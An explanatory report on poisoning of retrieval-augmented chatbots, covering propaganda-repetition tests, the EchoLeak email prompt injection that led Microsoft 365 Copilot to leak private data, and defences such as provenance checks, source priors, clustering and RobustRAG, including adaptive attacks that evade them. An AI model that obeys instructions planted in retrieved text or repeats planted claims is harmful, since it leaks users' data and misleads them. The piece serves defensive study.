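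Because the network publishes so much, it may also gain influence through other websites. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation and extremism, found 919 outside sites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also describes links in Wikipedia articles. A model that never retrieves a Pravda page could still repeat the network's claims from one of these sites.

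### Tests from 2026

Newer chatbots have also repeated propaganda in tests. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, they asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading question about each story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The rest of the answers included muddled ones as well as complete failures.

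NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it did not challenge the story in any way. By these criteria, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often than either. Chatbots and search engines returned state-controlled and state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates.

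State-aligned sites seem to have misled at least one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, which cited them more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. This is only a correlation, and a lack of good sources could have caused both the citations and the failures. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, and that some answers NPR marked as failures gave useful context.

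In a larger test, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models concerning the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the organisation's claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% directly debunked them. In one case, reported by Euronews (2026), Mistral Small 3.2 supported a false claim about cryptocurrency mining by Ukrainian officials and cited the organisation's supposed investigation as evidence. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will rely on it.

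The highest rates come from the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which deliberately chose topics with a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers it counted for each model. "Contested" claims are not necessarily false, so this category is broader than those in the other tests.

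| Test | What the questions covered | Answers | Share that repeated, supported or failed to debunk the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, with some prompts designed to produce misinformation | 450 from 10 chatbots | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on broad and very specific claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent stories, with neutral and leading questions | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 25% |
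| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 from 5 models | About 17%, plus 31% that used claims without naming their origin |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | About 70% |

The rates reflect the choice of questions at least as much as the models, so they can't show a trend over time. The highest rate comes from the test designed to find gaps in coverage, which supports Alyukov and colleagues' view that such gaps matter. By contrast, Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the widely covered massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, all except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. None of these tests measured how often real users ask about such subjects, so the share of everyday answers affected is unknown and probably much smaller than these rates.

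### Companies that want to be the source

Businesses also try to influence AI answers. Euronews describes a rapidly growing industry that aims to affect which sources AI models use. Its practitioners often call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), a term from a 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and co-authors. Investors put $96 million into one GEO company, Profound, in February 2026. Google argues in a guide for website owners that GEO is still search engine optimisation, the older practice of helping pages rank high in search results.

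Much of this work is harmless. A drug manufacturer that rewrites a leaflet in the words patients use makes the retriever more likely to find accurate information. But the supplement seller can use the same method to make a false page more likely to be retrieved. Both companies are trying to meet the retrieval condition. Zou and colleagues include biased product recommendations among the possible aims of poisoning, and NewsGuard reports that the Pravda network also uses search engine optimisation.

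Commercial influence may be harder to spot than political propaganda. A claim that one supplement is better than another is often a matter of opinion, so no fact-checker will have debunked it. Lesser-known products may also get few independent reviews, leaving chatbots little to retrieve besides the seller's own page. An audit would have to compare chatbots' recommendations before and after a company changes its pages, since a single answer that favours one brand doesn't show that anyone influenced it.

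### Instructions hidden in an email

Researchers have shown that hidden instructions can work in a commercial RAG system. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and send private information to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

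Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but not that criminals had used it.

The email met the same two conditions as the documents planted in the laboratory: it matched a question the employee would later ask, and its text changed what the model did. Anyone who knew the employee's address could add a document to the index, because the index included the employee's inbox.

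## Does checking where a document came from protect the answer?

Provenance checks can keep documents from unknown sources out of an index and reveal changes to approved ones, but they can't show that an approved document is true. In a small test, ranking documents by type of source still left at least one misleading document in the top five results for every question. Methods that compare information across sources have made answers more accurate, though mostly against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. Telling the model about its sources is not enough, because some current models correctly identify the more reliable source but then give its record almost no weight.

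### What a provenance record can establish

RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a guide to AI security, lists ways to check a digital document, including its metadata, digital signatures, certificates, watermarks and forensic analysis. Most of them test where a document came from or whether anyone has changed it. A digital signature can do both:

1. The regulator computes a hash of its leaflet, H(d), which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
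2. It signs the hash with a private key that only it holds: s = Sign(k_private, H(d)).
3. When the leaflet reaches the health website, the operator's software hashes the copy it received and uses the regulator's public key to check that s matches.
4. Anyone who later translates or splits the leaflet signs a further record containing the hashes of the text before and after.

RAG systems need the last step because their indexes store passages, and the regulator's signature on the whole leaflet won't match a passage taken from it. The linked records form a chain of custody.

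| Question about a document | Can a provenance record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the regulator issue it? | Yes, if the operator has the regulator's real public key |
| Has anyone altered it since? | Yes, for changes made after signing |
| Who translated, split or stored it? | Yes, if each of them signed a record |
| Is its advice correct? | No |
| Does it rest on different evidence from another page that agrees with it? | Only if both records name their original sources |
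| Does it answer this patient's question? | No |

The supplement seller can also sign the page that contains its false reassurance. The signature would prove that the page came from the seller, not that the reassurance is true.

A signature also stays valid after the issuer withdraws the document, so an operator has to check for withdrawals as well as signatures. Tran and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that was supposedly gone.

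### Allowlists, trust tiers and signed records

The simplest way to use provenance is an allowlist, a list of issuers whose documents may enter the index. The health website could accept pages only from medicines regulators and hospitals, which would exclude the seller. Trust tiers are less strict. The operator might put regulators in the top tier, hospitals in the next and unknown websites at the bottom, and give higher tiers more weight in the search. Tiers could also help against attacks like EchoLeak, in which the malicious email came from outside the company and an assistant could have treated it as untrusted.

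*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies these ideas to government systems that answer questions about taxes and benefits. The paper's two versions describe different systems.

The April 2026 version borrows from two schemes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets rules for signed records of how a program was built and from what code. C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) is a standard for attaching a signed history of origin and edits to images and other media. The April system requires a similar signed record for documents, gives each source a trust tier, and multiplies similarity by trust during retrieval. These checks can keep out forged documents from outsiders, but they don't stop insiders.

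The later version starts from the weakness that an employee with a valid key can change a figure and sign the altered document, which will then pass a signature check. Patil shows that comparing documents' vectors doesn't help much either. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the two versions of a passage with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 out of 1. Patil's proof that this must happen assumes that changing a number affects only that number's part of the calculation. This isn't strictly true of modern encoders, but the measurements support the conclusion.

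The later system therefore checks the figures. It extracts amounts and percentages, works out what each one refers to, and compares them with the same figures elsewhere in the collection. It also flags changes outside the usual government calendar, such as a new tax threshold in June. Patil tested it on 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax agency. The system caught all 430 altered figures, while a defence based only on vectors missed 351 of them.

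The test favoured the system, because Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages. These made up 86 of the 199 kinds of figure in the collection, so more than half had no second passage to check against. The two passages could also be sections of the same publication, so one insider might be able to edit both. Patil found no false alarms in 100 ordinary passages, but these contained no government figures, so this check didn't measure how often the system would block a legitimate update.

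Patil also simulated an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts the documents to evade it. Three of seven ways of disguising a figure, including writing it out in words, worked, and detection fell to 69%. Patil argues that a model is also less likely to repeat a disguised figure correctly. This is plausible for "103.3% of the prior year amount" but less so for "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars".

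Comparing copies of a figure can show that someone has changed one of them, but not that the original was wrong. Patil counts an IRS document and a Federal Register notice as independent because they reach the public through different channels, even though both report the same decision. If the agency made a mistake in that decision, both documents would contain it.

### Ranking by type of source

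Operators who can't check every document may still know what kind of source it came from. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, test a simple way to use this information:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim is the similarity between the question and the document, and λ(s) is a prior set in advance for each type of source s. The formula works like a safety re-ranker, except that it penalises low-trust sources instead of harmful content. The priors include 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose these values by judgement, not from data.

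The next table applies their priors to the patient's question about the two medicines. The passages and similarities are invented.

| Passage | Similarity | Source label | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's blog post that answers the question correctly | 0.90 | Blog | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Supplement seller's false reassurance | 0.88 | Blog | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Regulator's leaflet | 0.82 | Government | 0.90 | 0.74 |
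| Journal article on the painkiller that never mentions the other medicine | 0.70 | Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| The seller's page with a false label | 0.88 | Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Suppose the model reads the two top-ranked passages. With similarity alone, it gets the pharmacist's post and the seller's page, which contradict each other. With correct labels, it gets the leaflet and the journal article. This excludes the seller's page, but also the pharmacist's post, and the journal article doesn't answer the question. If the seller's page carries the false label, it ranks first, ahead of the leaflet. The prior then helps the attacker, because the seller's page ranked below the pharmacist's post on similarity alone.

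The formula ranks passage a above passage b only if

sim(a) / sim(b) > λ(b) / λ(a)

A blog post therefore has to be 1.9 times as similar to the question as a journal article to outrank it. The top search results usually differ in similarity by much less than that, so the prior often determines the order.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used ten questions to test the formula on 120 health documents, ten of which contained deliberately misleading medical claims. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The size of this gain is surprising because a prior contains no information about a document's topic. Relevant documents in this small collection probably came more often from highly rated types of source.

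The effect on misleading documents was much smaller. They fell from 16 of the 50 top-five places (32%) to 14 (28%). Their share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, one about cancer screening and the other about how well treatments work. For those two, the formula may have pushed harmless documents with low priors below misleading ones. Each of the two questions about drug interactions, the subject closest to the patient's, had two misleading documents in its top five with or without the priors.

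These results are also close to a best case, because the misleading documents were accurately labeled as AI-generated or written by users. They were harder to suppress when the researchers falsely labeled them as coming from more trusted sources. The study measured only which documents the search returned, so it doesn't show whether the answers improved. In other tests, single planted documents have changed models' answers, so reducing two misleading documents to one may not protect the answer.

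### Estimating reliability from links

Instead of setting priors by hand, a system can estimate how reliable each source or document is. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, a paper on a method earlier called RAGRank, do this for reports about hackers and malicious software. They adapt PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them:

α(dᵢ) = (1 − β)/n + β · Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) · α(dⱼ)

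Here α(dᵢ) is the authority of document i, n is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from document j to document i. Each document passes most of its authority to the documents it links to. Security reports rarely cite one another, so a language model infers a link when a newer document seems to continue the discussion in an older one. The final score can also include the author's record and reduce the authority of old documents.

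The system finds the 2k passages most similar to the question and keeps the k with the most authority. This prevents a famous but unrelated document from entering the results, but the system makes the final choice by authority alone. In the example above, with k = 2, the journal article could still displace the pharmacist's post.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on a set of general questions with one to five planted documents each, and it raised answer accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. They also tried five questions about hacking groups, each with ten planted passages. The system answered four correctly. For the fifth, the search returned only planted passages, and the model declined to answer because none had much authority.

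In another example, an attacker published a blog post calling a malicious web address harmless, then used the address in an attack. Without the authority scores, the model repeated the post's claim, but with them it replied that it didn't know.

The simulated attacker did not know about the authority scores. A more careful attacker could publish several documents that build on each other, or use a respected author's name. Jia and colleagues also noticed that the language model sometimes linked genuine documents to planted ones, because the planted ones contained true facts too.

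### Estimating reliability from search rank and agreement

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use a page's position in the search results as a sign of reliability. Search companies have spent decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings, so an attacker should find it harder to reach first place than tenth. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question separately from each passage.
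2. Another model tests every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The model answers again using only that set.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained a hidden instruction in the attack conditions.

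| Questions | System | No attack | Attack in first result | Attack in tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current events | Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| Current events | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced accuracy almost not at all when there was no attack. Agreement between passages probably accounts for most of the recovery, since the search ranking matters only in a tie.

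Shen and colleagues also prove that the chance of keeping a planted passage shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows. The proof assumes that at most one passage in five is planted and that the contradiction test makes few errors. With m genuine passages, the chance that the test wrongly finds a contradiction between two of them must be below 1/(2m). That limit is about 6% for eight passages and 0.6% for 80, so the test must be more accurate as the guarantee gets stronger. Their contradiction model is right about 91% of the time on a standard benchmark, although only some of its errors are false contradictions. The experiments are therefore more useful evidence than the proof.

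Search rank is also a weak sign of reliability in a data void, where supplement sellers could take the top results and form the largest group of sources that agree.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, give each source a record instead. Their method, RA-RAG, asks every source the same set of test questions and takes a vote on each answer. It then calculates the share of a source's answers that match the winners, wᵢ, and turns this into a voting weight:

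vᵢ = N·wᵢ − 1

The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing. If there are N sources, one that agrees with the others only 1/N of the time gets a weight of zero, the same weight it would get by picking at random from N different answers.

One example asks when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returned. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no date. An ordinary vote would choose 2018. But the two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which translate to weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 combined. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the system correctly chose 2017.

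Hwang and colleagues measured answers only with simulated sources. When the system chose from 1,000 sources by reputation alone, consulting the four most reliable, 68.9% of its answers were correct. When it consulted the four most reliable sources that had relevant information, 76.8% were correct.

With real sources, Hwang and colleagues tested only the reliability estimates. These were close to the shares of true statements they had calculated for two politicians and an account on X. For one politician, the method estimated 0.175 and the calculated share was 0.165. However, the politicians' statements all came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, and the method checked them through Google News, so it may have found articles by people who had already checked them. The researchers expect worse results on specialised subjects, where there is less to compare.

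Both ReliabilityRAG and RA-RAG depend on sources being independent. A system that treated the Pravda network's roughly 150 websites as separate sources could count one claim 150 times, and each site would be rated reliable because it agreed with the others. The system's operator can prevent this by grouping sites with the same owner, a provenance check that neither method performs by itself.

### Do models use information about their sources?

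A simpler option is to label each passage with its source and let the model assess its reliability. Early research on conflicting evidence did not test this. Wan and colleagues (2024) studied how a passage's relevance and style affected whether models adopted its answer, but did not study the effect of its source.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or product, and measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Overall, models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers.

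Repetition reversed these preferences. When two social media users each supplied the same table, all the models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice shifted preferences by 30 points, although it added no new source. But showing the table once with both users named above it shifted them by only 6 points. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. An attacker who plants five copies of a claim could benefit from this even if every copy is labelled with its true source.

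Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training a small model further and telling it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Removing duplicates would also work in this simple test, but Schuster and colleagues point out that it is harder with real documents.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested newer ones on scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had been right more often in the past. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it would support. Then they swapped the two records. The effect of the swap is

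Δ = P(choose B | B's source has the better record) − P(choose B | A's source has the better record)

A score of 100 means the model always agreed with the source that had the better record, and 0 means the records made no difference. The table also shows how much the models' choices depended on whether reports came from independent evidence.

| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independence (points) |
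|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could almost always identify the source with the better record, but they differed in how they used that information, so asking a model about its sources is a poor way to predict how it will use them. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record but barely responded to whether sources were independent, so an attacker might mislead it with a group of sites that repeat one report, if their records looked good. GPT-5.4 had the opposite pattern. The scenarios didn't establish which claim was true, so neither pattern is simply wrong.

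Instructions worked better here than in Schuster and colleagues' tests. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, adding a principle for weighing the evidence increased the effect of the records by 39 and 47 points, compared with an organised list of the same facts. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable change. An operator who supplies source labels should therefore include instructions for using them and test whether swapping the labels changes the answers.

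Source labels don't always make much difference. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another assistant, and they corrected every wrong answer in both cases. However, that experiment used proposed answers rather than retrieved documents.

### Sources with an interest in the answer

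A page's issuer can be genuine and its facts accurate, but the issuer may still have a reason to mislead. For example, a supplement seller might correctly report a study in which its product worked and leave out three in which it didn't. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026) focus on such cases in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They point out that a page may disclose a commercial interest in a passage the retriever doesn't select, so the model receives the claim without the disclosure.

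They judge each page in relation to a particular question, since a painkiller manufacturer has a stake in questions about painkillers but perhaps not in one about vaccines. A reviewer rates four things from 0 to 1: the incentive (I), how strongly the page argues for one side (A), how poorly it discloses its interest (O), and how independent it appears (P). The combined score is

S = (I · A · O · P)^(1/4)

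A product review with hidden sales commissions might score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which gives S = 0.87. The seller's own shop page might have the same incentive but disclose it fully, so O is 0 and the score is 0. That makes sense for someone who can see the full page. But if the retriever selects a paragraph without the disclosure, the text given to the model won't show that the claim comes from the seller. The score is still 0, so the method misses the kind of problem it was meant to solve.

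Two reviewers reviewed 200 real web pages returned for 20 questions. Of the 186 they could score, 72 (39%) reached the threshold of 0.5. The share was 55% for questions about products and software, 24% for politics, and 20% for health, finance and local services. Each reviewer rated a different half of the pages, so their agreement is unknown, and 20 questions are too few to estimate rates for the web.

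Zhou and colleagues propose four actions: pass the page on, pass it on with a note about its interest, exclude it, or send it to a person for review. Excluding every page above the threshold would have kept only 62% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages weighted more heavily, whereas adding a note keeps all of it. The website could then tell the patient that the company selling the supplement considers the combination safe, and that the regulator warns against it. However, this works only if the model includes the note's information in its answer, and Zhou and colleagues did not generate any answers to test whether it does.

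### New, local and dissenting sources

Source rankings can also suppress accurate information. In *AuthRank*, a document with no links pointing to it gets the lowest possible PageRank score, (1 − β)/n, whether it is a planted fake or the first report of a real attack. Authorship can raise the document's final score only if the author is already known. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that early reports matter most in their field, but they didn't measure how many genuine ones the method would suppress.

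Fixed priors have a similar effect on local sources. Suppose a pharmacist posts a warning about a contaminated batch of tablets two days before the regulator does. With Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors, the post would have to be 2.25 times as similar to the question to rank as high as an older government page that still describes the tablets as safe.

Institutions can also be wrong or have interests of their own. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but that outside interests can capture them and people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a more credible source on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A table that always ranks newspapers above individuals would have reversed that judgement.

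A low prior may still be right for most anonymous posts, and an operator could update the priors as evidence comes in. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried this by raising or lowering each source type's prior after every question, using the correct relevance labels as feedback. The prior for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. Blogs and users' posts never reached the top five, so they received no feedback and their priors never changed. To find out whether those priors were too low, an operator would need to show some low-ranked documents on purpose or ask people to review them.

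## Can screening and cross-checking the retrieved text stop poisoned documents?

A source's record is little help when its author is new or unknown, so many defences examine the retrieved text instead. These defences stop most attacks by people who don't know about them, but they do worse in the few tests where attackers adapt. One three-layer defence cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%, but the rate rose to 62% when the attacker reformatted the planted documents. The defence with the strongest guarantee has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. It works only while genuine passages clearly outnumber planted ones, and it loses accuracy on questions that require combining information from several passages.

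### Odd wording and exact copies

When attackers optimise a document automatically, the result can contain unnatural text. A filter can look for such text by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the wording hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the ones before it.

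GPT-4 wrote the false passages in the PoisonedRAG attack, so they read smoothly. Mohanty and colleagues cite the original test of this filter, which flags text that reads unnaturally. The test measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random planted document as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The filter scored 0.25 on the Natural Questions collection and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, so it usually rated planted documents as more natural than genuine ones. An operator could flag unusually smooth text instead, but that would also catch carefully edited leaflets and honest pages written with AI.

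A duplicate filter compares document hashes and deletes exact copies. GPT-4 wrote each planted passage separately, so no two were identical and the filter deleted none of them. When Mohanty and colleagues ran both filters together on Natural Questions, attack success fell only from 79% to 77%.

### Passages that resemble one another

Documents that an attacker plants for the same question tend to repeat one claim in similar words, even if none is an exact copy. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, treat this similarity as a warning sign. Their defence has two stages:

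1. Software sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their vectors and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. It also compares their wording, to avoid deleting genuine passages.
2. The model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining passages and sets aside those that conflict or are irrelevant. It then answers from whichever source it judges more reliable, its memory or the passages.

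An attacker can avoid the first stage by planting only one document, which has nothing to cluster with. The table shows results, in percent, for a single PoisonedRAG document with Mistral-Nemo-12B.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary RAG | 68 | 51 | 43 |
| Attack success, clustering only | 54 | 40 | 44 |
| Attack success, both stages | 13 | 11 | 12 |
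| Correct from memory, no documents | 57 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct with ordinary RAG, no attack | 78 | 69 | 82 |

Clustering gave little protection, as Zhou and colleagues expected, because they designed it for attacks with several documents. The second stage provided most of the protection, and it relies on the model's memory. The model could already answer most of these questions from memory, and on Natural Questions it did as well without documents as with them. People mainly need retrieval for recent or private information that the model never learned, and there its memory would be much less useful for detecting false passages.

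*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies clustering earlier, before the system selects its passages. It groups documents by their vectors and removes those too close to the centre of a group. A strict threshold could also remove legitimate documents that resemble each other, such as a regulator's leaflets written from a standard template, and keep the supplement seller's page.

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, treat similarity between passages as a good sign instead. They noticed that a planted document often resembles the question closely but has less in common with the genuine passages. Their method links each pair of retrieved passages, i and j, with the weight

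wᵢⱼ = max( sim(i, j) − α·[sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0 )

The first term rewards passages for resembling each other, and the second penalises them for resembling the question q too closely, with the constant α setting the size of the penalty. Scores then spread along the links as in PageRank, so a passage with strong links to others ranks higher. The system retrieves ten passages and gives the model the five highest-ranked.

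Zheng and colleagues tested three versions on GPT-3.5-Turbo with one PoisonedRAG document per question. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Version | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| Similarity of vectors, no penalty | 26.1 | 29.0 |
| Shared words, no penalty | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Shared words, with the penalty | 3.0 | 8.5 |

Ordinary re-rankers hardly changed the attack's success rate, because they rank passages by how well they match the question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts, the two versions without the penalty cut the rate by only about 10 points. Genuine passages may have less in common there. For example, a question about where a film's director was born needs one passage about the film and another about the director.

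GRADA also needs most of the retrieved passages to be genuine. Zheng and colleagues planted only one document, arguing that clustering could first merge several similar ones. But planted documents that differed enough to escape merging could raise one another's scores. Retrieving twice as many passages as the model needs helps against an attacker who plants five documents, but the attacker could plant ten.

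### Passages with unusual influence

A lone false passage has to outweigh several genuine ones to change the answer. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) look for signs of this in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier piece of text feeds into the next word. Their filter adds up the answer's attention weights on each passage and divides the sum by the total for all passages. If one passage has an unusually large share, the filter removes it and measures again. It stops when the shares are fairly even or when it has removed as many passages as the operator thinks an attacker could have planted.

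The researchers gave five models ten passages on current events, one of which was planted. False passages succeeded on 17–29% of questions without the filter and 6–9% with it. The success rate of hidden instructions fell from 14–88% to 2–10%. The filter also removed useful text, and when there was no attack, accuracy was 4 to 8 percentage points lower with the filter for four of the models.

Choudhary and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew about the filter. The attacker searched for wording that would still produce the false answer but draw less attention, and succeeded up to 35% of the time. The search took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computing per question and required access to the model and the exact genuine passages. The test covered only 20 questions per dataset, so 35% is seven questions, and the true rate could be from about 15% to 59%.

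The filter relies on at least two genuine passages containing the right answer. If only one does, the model's attention may concentrate on it so heavily that the filter removes it. For example, the filter could remove an accurate early warning that appears in only one source.

### Answering from one passage at a time

All these filters have to recognise a planted document. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, avoid that problem by limiting how much any passage can affect the answer. Their method, RobustRAG, has five steps:

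1. The system retrieves k passages, usually ten.
2. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each one only once per answer. A planted passage can't gain influence by repeating itself.
4. The software discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

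A second version combines the answers as the model writes. At each step, the model estimates the probability of every possible next word from each passage separately, and the system adds up the estimates for each word. No passage can add more than 1 to any word's total.

The guarantee is easiest to derive for questions with fixed options, where the separate answers are simply votes. Suppose that before an attack the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. An attacker then replaces k′ of the passages. At worst, each replacement takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so the lead becomes

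(a − k′) − (b + k′) = (a − b) − 2k′

The leading answer must therefore win if a − b > 2k′, whatever the planted passages contain.

Suppose the patient asks whether the two medicines are safe together and the system retrieves ten passages. Seven give "no", two give "yes" and one doesn't help. "No" leads by five votes, so the answer stays the same if an attacker replaces two passages but might change if the attacker replaces three.

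| Passages replaced | "No" | "Yes" | Winner in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

Xiang and colleagues use a less demanding condition for an attacker who can add passages but not alter existing ones. New passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, so only those votes can be lost. The system therefore counts only the k − k′ passages that would remain, and the leading answer must be ahead by more than k′ votes among them. If the three lowest-ranked passages were the two "yes" votes and the unhelpful one, the other seven would all be "no" votes, and the answer would survive three planted passages.

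The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system and adapts to the defence. But it shows only that the attack won't change the answer. If seven genuine leaflets repeated the same outdated advice, the system would protect that advice just as well. The operator must also guess how many passages an attacker could plant. In a data void, where there are few reliable sources, more of the retrieved passages could support the false answer than the true one from the start.

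For ordinary written answers, the researchers work out every combination of keywords an attacker could make the system keep, and check whether the final answer would be correct for all of them. With one planted passage in ten, RobustRAG was certain to answer correctly on 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of questions with short written answers. An attack may still fail on the rest. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate on current-events questions from 66–97% to 3–15%.

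The thresholds explain part of the gap between the two kinds of question. Under the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least one fifth of the answers. If four genuine passages and one planted passage produce answers and the other five produce none, one appearance is enough, so the attacker's keyword reaches the final step alongside the correct one.

### What isolation costs

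Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.2 to 3.7 times those of ordinary RAG. Ten separate answers don't take ten times as long, because the model reads only one passage for each.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Three research teams measured the accuracy of the keyword version of RobustRAG and of ordinary RAG when there was no attack, and the table shows their results.

| Tested by | Questions | Model | Correct, ordinary RAG (%) | Correct, RobustRAG (%) |
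|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | RealtimeQA | Mistral-7B | 69 | 71 |
| Choudhary and colleagues | RealtimeQA | Mistral-7B | 72 | 56 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Natural Questions | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 69 | 57 |
| Zhou and colleagues | HotpotQA | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 78 | 54 |

The results in the first two rows differ sharply, although both teams used the same type of model, the same source of questions and ten passages from Google Search. Differences in prompts, model versions or the 100 questions they sampled may explain this. Each team also had an interest in the result, since Xiang and colleagues developed RobustRAG and the other team developed rivals to it.

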